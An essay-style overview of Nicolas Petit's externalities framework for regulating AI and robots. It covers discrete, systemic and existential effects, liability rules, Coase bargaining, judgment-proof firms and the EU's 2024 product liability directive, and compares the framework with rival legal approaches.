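# Nicolas Petit's externalities framework for regulating AI and robots

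## Existing law or new rules: the question Petit asked

Nicolas Petit's externalities framework is a method for deciding when artificial intelligence (AI) and robots need their own legal rules. Petit holds that the legal response to an AI system should depend on the kind of effect it has on third parties, good or bad, rather than on its technology or the branch of law it falls under. Courts would deal with isolated effects, such as a single accident. Regulators would deal with effects on a large part of the population, after experimental trials where possible. Societies would decide in advance, without such trials, about effects that could end or transform humanity.

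Petit, then a law professor at the University of Liège, published the proposal in *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2017), a 31-page working paper dated 9 March. His slides for a lecture in Namur, Belgium, a few months earlier, *Intelligences artificielles* (2016), already contained the three classes of effect and a table matching each class with litigation, regulation or collective choice. The working paper's four sections cover the regulatory approaches then in circulation, the trade-offs of regulating, liability as a case study, and the method. Petit and De Cooman restated the argument at greater length in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (2020), which reappeared a year later as a peer-reviewed chapter in a Routledge handbook.

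An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on third parties rather than on those who carry it out. For example, a firm that replaces workers with machines does not pay for the unemployment that follows, and most of the benefit goes to others when a firm works out good ethical standards for AI. Economists expect markets to produce too much of the first activity and too little of the second, and Petit and De Cooman add that a government acting in the public interest can correct both with taxes, subsidies or direct legal controls. In this public interest theory of regulation, a social planner, an imagined authority that wants only the general good, steps in where markets fail. The planner can act before the harm (ex ante), as with a licence or a ban, or after it (ex post), as when a court awards damages.

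In the working paper, Petit gives the planner two options for dealing with AI and robots. The planner can write specific rules and set up specific institutions, or can leave disputes to Hume's three "fundamental laws of nature", by which Petit means the ordinary rules on property and liability, contract law, and the courts. (David Hume's own three, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, were the stability of possession, its transfer by consent and the performance of promises, so liability for accidents is Petit's addition.) This framing makes existing law the default, and any departure from it needs a reason. Someone already owns the robot, someone sold it under a contract, and a court can already hear the neighbour's complaint. In 2020 Petit and De Cooman wrote explicitly that the size of the departure should depend on the type of externality.

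### Where lawyers had started

Lawyers had mostly come to the subject in one of two ways, and Petit was satisfied with neither.

Under the disciplinary approach, lawyers take each field of law in turn and ask how it would handle AI. Copyright protects original works, so they ask whether a machine can be an author. A patent requires an inventive step, so they ask what counts as inventive once machines do the inventing. Lawyers need facts to apply their rules to, and where no real disputes exist yet, they make some up. Petit's 2016 slides list two drawbacks: the lawyers have imperfect information, and they create avoidable legal problems. Petit and De Cooman give an example in their 2020 paper. Most science fiction written before 2000 put the people of 2015 to 2025 in flying cars, with a human at the controls. If legal experts had legislated on that basis, they write, the result would have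 been "a detailed, useless law of flying cars", while the cars that engineers built were driverless and stayed on the road.

They also make a nearly opposite complaint, that reasoning from existing rules leaves blind spots. Existing law covers how humans treat machines but hardly addresses how machines treat humans, because lawmakers assumed humans were superior. Their example is a world ruled by an AI, in which people might need minority rights. This example is itself science fiction, which makes it an odd fit with the flying cars. The point about poor information is the stronger of the two.

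The functional approach, which Petit's slides call "pragmatic", is to start from classes of application, such as drones or driverless cars, and identify the legal problems each one raises. Petit's standard example is *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a Stanford study panel. The panel examined eight sectors, from transport to entertainment, and arrived at nine legal and political topics. One merit of the method is that it gives prominence to certification, taxation and politics, which hardly come up when lawyers take one field of law at a time.

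The weakness of new rules for AI is that they tend to duplicate existing law. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook ridiculed the idea of a separate law of cyberspace by comparing it to a "law of the horse", a collection of every rule involving horses. He thought students would learn more from the general rules. Petit and De Cooman apply the same criticism to AI, using the example of a robot gardener that does damage while mowing a lawn. A legislature doesn't need to pass a statute on robot gardeners to settle who pays. Their more general argument is that because AI imitates human conduct, a law for the conduct of AI will tend to copy the law for the conduct of humans.

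That argument is weaker than the example. In discussing patents, Petit and De Cooman themselves observe that a discovery no skilled person would expect may be trivial for a superintelligent machine. In that case, copying the human rule would give the wrong result. Deep learning models also differ from a human gardener in ways that Currie (2025) stresses: people cannot see how the models work, and the models can keep changing after release. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and critic of Easterbrook, made a related point in 1999. He replied that cyberspace deserved study in its own right because it exposed the limits of law, which is only one of the forces that steer behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and the architecture of computer code. The law of the horse still supports the modest principle that a machine's newness is not enough to justify a new rule, though some particular property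 of the machine may be.

By 2020 the survey had grown from two approaches to four "models", each with a fault. The disciplinary approach became the black letter model, named after the lawyers' term for settled law. Its fault is irrelevance. The functional approach became part of the emergent model, which is named for its adherents' assumption that AI produces new phenomena and has the fault of redundancy.

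Petit and De Cooman raise three objections to the ethical model, which bases regulation on moral principles. Organisations can use talk of ethics to delay or replace binding law. Companies can move their research to countries with low standards. And people disagree about what is right. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, the answers fell into three clusters of countries with different preferences. The last model is risk regulation, which is meant to reduce the probability or severity of harm in advance. In 2019 a German government commission proposed a version with five levels, ranging from no special measure to a complete or partial ban. Petit and De Cooman object that frightened publics push lawmakers into misusing the model, which is a criticism of politics more than of the model. Petit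 had listed this danger, along with three others, from the start.

### The risks of regulating and of waiting

The first item on Petit's 2016 list is "disabling regulation", meaning rules that stop useful innovation. The later paper's example is European data protection law, which obliges organisations to limit the personal data they process to what their purpose requires. Developers of AI systems generally want large datasets, so a rule that protects privacy can make their systems perform worse.

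Knee-jerk regulation follows an accident. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes decided to give up nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. Petit and De Cooman expect something similar if a faulty AI autopilot causes an airliner to crash. People tolerate fewer accidents from machines than from other people, so legislators might ban such autopilots even where human-controlled flights are less safe. It would be better to improve how pilots and machines work together. Fear of a shock can also mislead lawmakers into legislating in advance against rare disasters that nobody can predict.

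Another worry is that interest groups can capture a regulator and bend the rules to their own advantage. Petit and De Cooman give the example of car insurance. Many countries require drivers to insure themselves. As cars take over the driving, the case for holding the manufacturer liable instead of the driver grows stronger. Insurers would then have much less bargaining power, because they would be dealing with a few large manufacturers instead of countless individual drivers, and the manufacturers might even start insuring themselves. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to lobby for compulsory driver insurance even in cars that nobody drives. Public bodies have interests too. Petit and De Cooman cite research on Australian policing, which found that the most successful information technology was the kind that checked for outstanding traffic warrants, and that it brought in a great deal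 of money in fines.

Capture poses a problem for Petit that the other dangers do not, because public interest theory assumes a planner whom insurers cannot capture. Economists have long treated capture as that theory's main rival. The framework is designed to guide a well-meaning authority and has no safeguard of its own against one with other aims, although a rule that ties the response to a stated kind of effect at least gives critics a standard to hold the authority to.

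The last danger is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to act well, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change easily. Judges avoid part of this dilemma because they wait until someone sues and so never have to choose when to step in. But this means they also act late, as the legal scholar Michael Gemignani noted in the 1980s. To get around the dilemma, Petit proposes testing rules on a small scale first.

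Petit and De Cooman think that leaving everything to the courts would be worse than legislating, although the four dangers, taken alone, would support it. Nobody knows in advance how a court will apply old liability rules to a new machine. This uncertainty keeps investors away, and a clear statute may deter them less. Petit and De Cooman draw on Ryan Calo, an American scholar of robot law, who warned that the threat of lawsuits could push money towards robots with narrow functions, whose risks a manufacturer can manage, and away from robots that owners can put to many uses.

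Some economists go further and argue that strict rules can help innovation. The Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995, is that well-designed environmental standards can trigger innovation whose benefits offset part of the cost of complying and sometimes exceed it. Petit's 2016 lecture listed only dangers, but in *L'IA et sa régulation* (2017) he also listed the Porter hypothesis as an opportunity, along with equality, competition and openness.

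The evidence in the 2020 paper is mixed. European rules on scrapped vehicles required manufacturers to make 85% of each car reusable or recyclable by 2015, far more than the industry had anticipated, and manufacturers changed how they designed cars. Yet strict emission limits also led Volkswagen to install software that cheated the tests. For AI, Petit and De Cooman offer only a proposal to speed up visas for skilled workers, which may well help innovation but is not a strict standard. Later scholars have not settled how regulation affects innovation. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, complain that legal scholars still have no sound theory of how law and innovation relate. Herbosch (2026) disputes the idea that regulation inevitably impedes progress, and finds too little nuance both in the European Union's AI Act and in the recurring American proposal to suspend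 state laws on AI. If the effect of regulation on innovation varies from rule to rule, then "more law" and "less law" are both poor policies, and a planner needs some other ground for choosing, for which Petit proposes externalities.

### Two rival remedies for piecemeal law

Liu, Maas and colleagues (2020) also reject piecemeal treatment but start from a different basis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, they use deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, as a warning example. In 2019 Virginia banned their use for pornography without the subject's consent, and bans in California and China followed within months. Each law dealt with one visible abuse. They think the deeper threat is that people stop believing any recording, so that a politician caught on film can call the film a fake. Technical fixes were also short-lived. Early detectors looked for faces that didn't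 blink, but within a few months the forgers' software could produce faces that did.

Liu and colleagues conclude from such cases that piecemeal regulation is driven more by a problem's publicity than by its importance, treats symptoms, and relies on problems staying solved. They also regret that lawyers have no way to rank problems by the breadth, severity and duration of their effects. Petit's classes come close to such a ranking, but Liu and colleagues argue their case by discussing Easterbrook, Lessig, Calo and Calo's critic Jack Balkin, and do not mention Petit in that argument.

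The model of Liu and colleagues covers only those uses of AI that displace basic legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or upset the working of the legal system. It can therefore rank problems very differently from Petit's framework, which looks at externalities. A song written by a machine may unsettle the notion of authorship yet harm almost nobody, while mass unemployment may ruin a region without challenging any legal doctrine. Liu and colleagues' model is more useful to a scholar who wants to know where the law will break down, and Petit's to a legislator with limited time who has to decide which problem to take up first.

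Matthijs Maas, one of the co-authors, came nearer to Petit in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021). Maas sorts existing work into technology-centric approaches, which focus on single applications, and law-centric ones, which focus on existing fields and doctrines. These are almost exactly Petit's functional and disciplinary approaches. Maas finds them "siloed" but wants to complement them, not replace them, by asking how, when and why an application enables people to change what they do, and when such a change justifies new regulation, which Petit had asked in different words in 2017.

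Maas sorts problems into six "problem logics" that recur across domains, whereas Petit sorts effects by how many people they reach, how often and for how long. A design fault and a deliberate attack that injured the same number of people equally badly would look alike on Petit's scale, though a regulator would be unlikely to use the same tools against both.

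## Three kinds of externality: discrete, systemic and existential

In the 2016 slides, Petit called isolated effects "sporadic" externalities and gave a drone crash as an example. In the 2017 abstract, Petit changed the word to "discrete". Neither text includes criteria for classifying an effect. Petit and De Cooman added criteria in 2020 by giving each class four properties.

A discrete externality is personal, random, rare or endurable. It is personal if it affects people as individuals, random if everyone has the same chance of experiencing it, and endurable if it does not drastically lower or raise anyone's quality of life. In the paper's typical case, a robot gardener with a faulty vision module mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide.

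A systemic externality is local, predictable, frequent or unsustainable. "Local" is an odd word here, since it means the effect reaches a sizeable part of the population. An effect is predictable if a well-meaning authority could foresee it, and frequent if it keeps happening. It is unsustainable if it has a lasting effect on a group's well-being, as when the poor get steadily poorer and the rich richer.

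For discrete and systemic externalities, any one of the four properties is enough. An existernality, Petit's word for an existential externality, must have all four of its own properties. It must be global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal. A global effect strikes regardless of country, age or class. "Improbable" means that sensible people usually dismiss the event as fiction, and "unpredictable" means that they misjudge its timing and likelihood. A terminal effect could extinguish humanity "as we know it". Petit and De Cooman count damage to the ethical foundations of society as terminal, as well as mass death. Here they follow Gemignani, who asked whether the law should forbid a machine that decides guilt or innocence from taking human form.

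Petit and De Cooman give these examples, among others:

| Class | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | An industrial robot suddenly restarts and kills a factory worker | A delivery drone notices a thief and alerts the police, who stop the burglary |
| Systemic | Data-hungry AI systems reduce privacy throughout society | AI monitoring of people who have not consented improves disaster relief |
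| Existernality | Autonomous weapons lead to permanent war | Time travel, human minds copied onto computers, exploration of the cosmos |

Externality is broader than risk in two ways and narrower in one. It includes benefits, such as a drone foiling a burglary, whereas risk regulation deals only with harm. It also includes harms that everyone expects, which "risk" describes poorly, such as job losses at a firm that has announced it will replace its clerks with software. If a farmer's robot ruins the farmer's own crop, however, an economist would see a risk but no externality, because the person who chose to use the robot also bears the loss.

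### Who counts as a third party

Petit and De Cooman would count the ruined crop as an externality, since they define a third party as "any party other than the AI system". Taken literally, this makes the owner, the operator and even the manufacturer third parties. The only party that isn't a third party is then the machine, which has no money to pay for the harm. They narrow the definition somewhat when they write that an externality exists if the AI system "or its governor", meaning whoever is in charge of it, fails to bear the cost or capture the benefit. The worker killed by the industrial robot is a third party under either version.

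Economists might disagree that a factory worker's accident is an externality. *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?*, an article from the American Institute for Economic Research, quotes George Stigler's definition of an externality as an effect "upon a person who was not a party to the decision". A factory worker has agreed to an employment contract, and the wage may already include payment for danger, in which case the employer has paid for the danger in advance. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, writing for Econlib, an online economics library, puts the extra pay that American workers receive for risking injury at about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars. Workers who face a 1 in 25,000 chance of being killed each year earn about $280 more, which comes to $7 million per death.

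The argument depends on workers knowing the danger, and Viscusi accepts that some do not. A worker cannot bargain over a hidden fault that makes a robot restart without warning, and has no contract with the robot's manufacturer. At least part of the harm is therefore external even by the economists' test.

Layoffs are a harder case for Petit, because they are a standard example of a systemic externality in the framework. In a 2015 comment at Econlib, the economist David Henderson denied that a chief executive who lays off 5,000 workers creates a negative externality, arguing that the workers are in a market relationship with the firm and can try to renegotiate. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition, which the libertarian Cato Institute cites, leads to a similar result because it excludes effects that work through the price system, such as falling wages and cheaper goods.

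*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers a better economic reason to worry about layoffs. In its model, several identical firms each choose what share of their workers to replace with AI. Laid-off workers are also customers, and they spend less if nothing replaces their lost income. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but loses only part of the sales, while its rivals lose the rest. If ten equal firms shared a market, for example, a firm whose layoffs removed $1 million of spending would lose only about $100,000 in sales. As a result, each firm automates more than is good for the firms as a group.

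This effect also works through markets, so Laffont's wording might still exclude it, but it leaves the firms worse off than if they had all held back. Under public interest theory, that is a reason for a planner to step in. The model is deliberately simple, and in the past new kinds of work have largely made up for the jobs that machines took. Still, the model identifies a market failure, which job losses alone do not. Petit's broad definition covers many harms that matter to people, but a planner who uses economics to justify a new rule will often need to show something more, such as a hidden danger or a cost that falls on rivals.

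### Single accidents and yearly totals

A discrete externality is personal, random, rare or endurable, while a systemic one is local, predictable, frequent or unsustainable. These properties look like four pairs of opposites, and taking one from each pair gives 16 combinations. Because a single property is enough to put an effect in a class, one combination is purely discrete, one is purely systemic, and the other 14 are both.

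Harms that are random individually can be predictable in total. A fleet of driverless cars that covered 20 billion kilometres a year and killed one bystander per 200 million kilometres would kill about 100 people a year. Nobody could say who would die, but if the deaths were independent of one another, the total would lie between roughly 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20, which is predictable enough for any authority. A trial fleet with the same software that drove 20 million kilometres a year would kill one person a decade on average. Whether the deaths are a rare accident or a foreseeable public problem therefore depends on how far the fleet drives, even though the risk per kilometre is the same.

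Adding up the effects can also turn a harm into a benefit. If human drivers would have killed 200 bystanders over the same distance, the full fleet saves 100 lives a year. The planner then faces 100 discrete harms that together form part of a systemic benefit. Before using the scheme, the planner has to decide whether to classify one death, one manufacturer's fleet or driverless cars in general. The classifications can differ without contradiction, because a court can hear a family's claim while a regulator monitors the death rate.

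Petit and De Cooman admit that the classification is imperfect. In their example, a self-driving car malfunctions and seriously injures a bystander. They accept that the accident is personal, random and rare, but they hesitate to call it discrete because it also affects the victim's family and reveals a defect that worries the wider public. They don't think it is systemic either, because it is not frequent, local or unsustainable.

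By their own rule the accident is plainly discrete, since it has three of the four properties and needs only one. Their hesitation suggests that in practice they weigh the properties together. But they do so inconsistently, because their table lists the death of the worker killed by the industrial robot as a discrete externality, and that worker might have a family too. The point about the defect is more important. One human driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers, but a software fault is present in every car that runs the same software. A single accident can therefore be evidence of a systemic problem before many people have died.

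In *Governing Hyperobjects*, the economist Potts (2025) draws the line between individual and systemic effects differently. Potts lists job displacement, privacy violations and unequal access as private harms, and security threats, disruption of the whole economy and alignment failures (AI systems not acting as people intend) as systemic risks. Petit classes lost jobs and lost privacy as systemic. The disagreement is again mostly about the unit of analysis, since Potts seems to have in mind the person who loses a job, and Petit the labour market. If enough people lose their jobs, the result is the economic disruption that Potts calls systemic.

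Potts also objects more radically to conventional law and economics as a whole, without mentioning Petit. The philosopher Timothy Morton coined the term "hyperobject" for things, such as global warming, that are so spread out in time and space that nobody ever sees the whole of them. Potts argues that AI has become one. Its externalities have no clear boundaries, and regulators cannot stand outside it or divide it into parts that they can control separately. If Potts is right, AI's effects cannot be sorted into three classes.

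But Potts concedes that people can still treat any particular AI system as an ordinary object and regulate it, so Petit's framework still applies to the robot gardener and the driverless fleet. The comparison with global warming also supports Petit more than Potts, because many governments tax carbon emissions source by source even though nobody can observe the whole climate at once. The objection is stronger for diffuse effects, such as a general loss of privacy, where no one can say how much each system contributed.

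### Costs and benefits

Petit and De Cooman acknowledge that deciding whether an externality is good or bad "involves a good deal of subjective judgment". Their example is machines replacing workers. The machines may lower prices by working faster and more efficiently, though the cost of buying and controlling them could cancel out the saving. They also put people out of work.

Some of this difficulty goes away if the planner lists the effects separately. The worker who loses a job is worse off and the shopper who pays less is better off. Neither fact is especially subjective, but people disagree about how much weight to give each. Recording only a net "positive" or "negative" hides that disagreement.

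Other examples are harder to separate. Petit and De Cooman's table lists a general loss of privacy as a systemic cost and the monitoring of people without their consent as a systemic benefit, because it improves disaster relief, yet the same cameras could produce both. Even the drone that foils a burglary may film passers-by who don't want to be filmed. Existernalities are more uncertain still. Petit and De Cooman remark that some people see time travel as a threat to humanity and others as an improvement. A planner can use the scheme to classify how far an effect reaches, but needs another basis for deciding whether to discourage it or pay for more of it.

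### Catastrophes that become likely

An existernality must have all four properties, including improbability, so a catastrophe stops being one when experts come to think it likely. If they can also say roughly when to expect it, it becomes predictable, as systemic externalities are, and for those Petit recommends experimental trials. A danger to all humanity would therefore leave the class that warrants action without trials just as it became more pressing.

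Petit and De Cooman's existernalities include malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans and hostile to them. Potts cites a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact by perhaps 2028. The forecast may be wrong, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues treat superhuman AI as a real possibility.

In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Petit and De Cooman partly answer this objection by distinguishing distant existernalities, which have all four properties, from imminent ones, which lack unpredictability. A catastrophe that experts foresee would therefore still count as an existernality. This is sensible, but it contradicts their statement that the properties are cumulative. It also doesn't solve the problem of improbability, because an imminent event can hardly be improbable.

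The simplest repair is to define an existernality as an effect that is global and terminal, and to drop "improbable" and "unpredictable", which Petit and De Cooman define by what people believe about the event rather than by the event itself. The likelihood of a catastrophe would still affect how urgently a planner acted, but not whether it counted as an existernality.

### The "moral twist"

In 2020 Petit and De Cooman called their model one of externalities "with a moral twist", a phrase that is not in the 2017 abstract. They claim that the model goes beyond grading dangers by probability and escapes the "tyranny of numbers" because it makes ethical concerns central. Their definitions give this claim little support. They refer to how many people an effect reaches, how often it happens and how long it lasts, which can all be measured, and none of the twelve properties refers to right or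 wrong.

The contrast with risk regulation is also weaker than they suggest. They treat the precautionary principle as part of risk regulation and describe it as a moral duty to do everything possible to avoid catastrophe. The clearer advantages of their scheme are that it includes benefits and harms that are certain to happen, and these advantages have little to do with morality.

Judging whether an effect is good or bad involves ethics, but Petit and De Cooman offer no method for it. Their objection to the ethical model, that people disagree about what is right, applies here too.

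Gemignani's machine judge best supports the moral twist. If a robot in human form convicted innocent people no more often than a human judge does, its error rate would be no cause for concern, but a planner who counts damage to the ethical foundations of society as an externality could still object. Petit's 2016 slides already listed a harm of this kind, "Kantian dehumanisation", among the negative existernalities. But the machine judge would not qualify as an existernality under the cumulative definition, because one country's decision to appoint robot judges would not be global, and few people would dismiss the plan as fiction once that country's parliament was debating it.

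## Discrete effects: courts and ordinary liability law

Petit would leave discrete effects to the ordinary courts, without new legislation. Petit and De Cooman argued in 2020 that these effects are too small to affect society much, and that the general rules of property, contract and liability already cover them, as in the case of the poisoned cat. They also argued that judges can try different answers, compare the results and borrow from one another because they decide one case at a time.

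The claim about size doesn't follow from the definition, because an effect counts as discrete if it is rare, and a rare harm can be enormous. A failure in a chemical plant's control software could poison a town even if it happened only once a century. The accident would also count as systemic because it reaches many people, and the definitions provide no rule for choosing between the two labels. The argument for courts is therefore strongest for harms that are both small and isolated, such as a quarrel between two neighbours.

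### The robot gardener and the hotel

Petit's 2016 slides give an example of such a dispute. A, a farmer, uses a robot gardener to water crops at night. B opens a hotel next door and wants quiet for the guests. A can refit the robot for €5,000, or B can install double glazing for €10,000.

Suppose the noise would cost B more than €10,000 in lost bookings, so either remedy is better than none. If B has a right to quiet, A pays for the refit. If A is free to make noise, it is cheaper for B to pay A to refit the robot than to buy the glazing. Petit puts the payment at €5,000, though A could hold out for anything up to €10,000. The robot becomes quiet in both cases, and the law affects only who pays. This is the economist Ronald Coase's theorem, which says that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will find the cheapest solution whoever holds the right.

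| | A and B can bargain | A and B cannot bargain |
|---|---|---|
| B has a right to quiet | A refits the robot: €5,000 | A refits the robot: €5,000 |
| A is free to make noise | B pays A to refit the robot: €5,000 | B installs double glazing: €10,000 |

Bargaining may fail because the neighbours dislike each other or because A asks for too much. If A is also free to make noise, B spends €10,000 on glazing when A could have solved the problem for €5,000, which wastes €5,000. A court can prevent this waste by holding A liable. Petit's rule for such cases is to place liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If A's solution cost €10,000 and B's glazing cost €5,000, the same rule would leave B to buy the glazing.

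Courts need good information to apply this rule. If the noise cost B only €3,000, the cheapest option would be to tolerate it. A judge who ordered silence would force A to spend €5,000 to prevent a €3,000 loss, while a judge who awarded damages would let A pay B €3,000 and keep watering.

Petit ends the example by considering the programmers, C, D and E. If C could quieten the robot for €500 by changing its code, C would be the cheapest cost avoider. Holding A liable would still work well enough, because A could hire C.

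The answer changes if the new code costs €20,000 and works on every robot of the same model. The €5,000 refit looks cheapest to a judge who hears only A and B. But if 100 farms have the same problem, the refits cost €500,000 in total, while the code still costs €20,000. No single farmer would order the code, but the manufacturer would if the farmers could pass their bills back under their contracts of sale. The cheapest cost avoider can therefore depend on how many copies of a machine are in use, which a judge in a single lawsuit may never learn.

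### Who pays under existing law

Belgian law, as Petit described it in 2016, let a victim sue the person whose conduct caused the harm, the keeper of the thing that caused it, or the manufacturer. Petit saw a risk that these rules would cover too little or too much when applied to robots. A robot that acts on its own might have no keeper in the legal sense. Like a Swiss army knife, an "open" robot has no normal use against which to judge whether it is defective, because owners can adapt it to many uses. But open robots could also expose manufacturers to so many claims that they switch to making specialised machines, as Calo had warned.

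As a remedy, Calo proposed in a 2011 article, "Open Robotics", that Congress give the makers of open robots limited immunity from lawsuits over what owners do with them, much as American law protects gun makers and website operators. The makers would remain liable for unsafe products, so they would pay if a household robot's arm fell off and broke a child's foot. The owner would be liable for an injury caused by programming the robot to juggle knives.

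Petit and De Cooman describe immunity for makers of open robots as a trade-off between safety and incentives. Under Petit's own test, a maker who could block a common misuse with a €1 sensor may be by far the cheapest cost avoider, but immunity would remove the maker's reason to fit the sensor. Immunity is also a special rule for robots, so anyone who thinks open robots need it can't also claim that existing law suffices. Petit and De Cooman seem to accept this, because they list immunity for developers among the possible policies for systemic benefits and cite a 1994 American statute on small aircraft as a precedent.

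A victim could sue the robot itself only if the law treated it as a legal person, as it does a company. Kovač (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, advises against this. A robot owns nothing, so it could pay only from money that someone else had set aside for it. If the owner's liability were limited to that fund, the owner would have little reason to prevent harm that exceeded it.

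### Defendants who cannot pay

Companies can also be "judgment-proof", the economists' term for a defendant with too little money to pay what a court awards. Suppose a firm with €10 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance of causing €100 million of harm. The expected harm is €1 million, but the firm can lose no more than its €10 million, so it expects to pay only €100,000. Society would benefit if the firm spent €500,000 on a precaution that removed the risk, but the firm would skip it. Only a firm with more than €50 million in assets would have a financial reason to take the precaution.

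Kovač cites the general version, by the economist Steven Shavell. A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. A firm that can pay in full minimises x + p(x)h, so it spends until −p′(x)h = 1, where one more euro of care prevents one euro of expected harm. A firm whose assets y are smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y, so it stops sooner, at −p′(x)y = 1. The poorer the firm, the less care it takes.

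Kovač is most concerned about AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend, and concludes that the law needs efficient safety rules set in advance. Such rules are unnecessary for many discrete harms, because almost any manufacturer can afford to compensate someone for a small loss, such as harm to a cat. Petit and De Cooman also observe that insolvency is less of a concern with car manufacturers than with individual drivers. Liability is harder to rely on when a small firm sells a dangerous product, because the firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

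Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could see how careful the firm was. If full cover cost €1 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, the firm would have reason to spend €500,000 on the precaution. Insurers that could not tell whether the firm had taken it would charge the same either way, and the firm would again do nothing. In that case, a regulator who could inspect the system would do better than a court that waited for the accident.

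### Losses too small to sue over and causes nobody can find

Courts can also fail when the defendant is rich. If a faulty update makes a million robot vacuum cleaners each ruin a €20 rug, the total loss is €20 million. But a lawsuit costs far more than €20, so hardly anyone sues and the manufacturer has little reason to test the next update. Petit leaves such losses to the courts because each is personal and endurable, but those same properties discourage victims from suing.

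With other harms, the victim has good reason to sue but cannot prove what went wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be a line of code, poor training data or an unforeseen interaction between several subsystems. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a driver died when his Tesla, on autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. The plaintiffs blamed the car's design, while Tesla blamed the driver's inattention. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a motorcyclist collided with a self-driving test vehicle, and the parties disagreed about how much the vehicle's human safety driver had contributed to the crash.

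Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on who was right. This weakens the hope that judges will experiment and learn from one another, because a private settlement leaves other judges with no reasoning to follow.

### Dickinson's case for the common law

Dickinson nevertheless wants to rely on the courts far more than Petit does. Dickinson argues that the general rules of the common law, which judges develop case by case, can deal with most new technology, and that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". The argument covers deepfakes, online fraud and defamation by chatbots, as well as accidents.

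Defamation is the most persuasive example. Chatbots have falsely stated that an Australian mayor went to prison for bribery and that an American activist took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Defamation law was made for human speakers, but it can cover these cases because a publisher can be liable for a false statement it did not write, if it was at fault in publishing it. In 1983 an American court allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A company that learns of its chatbot's false statement and keeps publishing it is in a similar position.

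Dickinson lists several options for accidents that nobody can explain, without insisting on any. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance, or impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. They could also apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a court presumes carelessness if such accidents ordinarily happen only when someone is careless. When Toyota drivers sued over cars that accelerated without warning, a court let the litigation proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug. Dickinson also mentions legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and machines doing the same task. A judge could apply that test without understanding the code, but the victim of a better-than-average system would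 get nothing, even if the accident was absurd.

The listed options give judges ways to handle these cases, but much remains unsettled, because the same victim could recover everything under one option and nothing under another. Leaving losses to private insurance compensates people who have bought it but gives the manufacturer no reason to take more care.

Dickinson answers that statutes written for one technology are usually worse. In 1901 Minnesota required elevator operators to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. More recently, a Mississippi law required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, withdrew from the state, and Dickinson cites this as evidence that such rules entrench large companies. These examples are good reasons to distrust hasty legislation, but they don't establish that courts can handle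 every harm.

One of Dickinson's own examples suggests that courts alone can't deal with small harms to many people. Some websites trick customers with false countdown timers and hidden subscription boxes. Dickinson correctly argues that existing law already prohibits this, but much of that law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which a regulator enforces. The choice between old and new law is separate from the choice between courts and regulators, though Petit's framework tends to combine them. For harms such as a million ruined rugs, the best remedy may be an old statute that a regulator enforces.

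### Two European directives

European lawmakers chose a course between Petit's default and a special law for AI. They rewrote the general rules on defective products and abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability.

The new product rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover only products that companies first sell or bring into use after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products. Software now expressly counts as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that controls a product's software is also responsible for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

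The directive most helps victims who cannot find the cause of the harm. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary conditions caused the harm, as when a car swerves on an empty road. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Manufacturers can rebut each presumption. Countries must also publish the final judgments of their appeal courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database, which should make it easier for judges to learn from one another.

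Small losses and insolvent firms get less attention. When individual losses are small, an organisation may sue on behalf of many victims where European or national law allows it. If the liable firm is insolvent, governments may choose to set up compensation schemes. These schemes do not make other firms more careful.

The directive covers only people, not companies, and only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. It would not help Petit's hotel, because noise does not damage property and the directive does not cover lost bookings. A and B would still depend on their country's ordinary law. The directive moves slightly towards Calo's position, because a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. But it forbids national laws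 that limit liability towards victims, so a country could not grant Calo's immunity where the robot was defective.

The Commission's abandoned proposal dealt with fault, such as a hospital's careless use of a diagnostic system. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the file, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that the fault caused the damage and let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would likely withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. A parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October.

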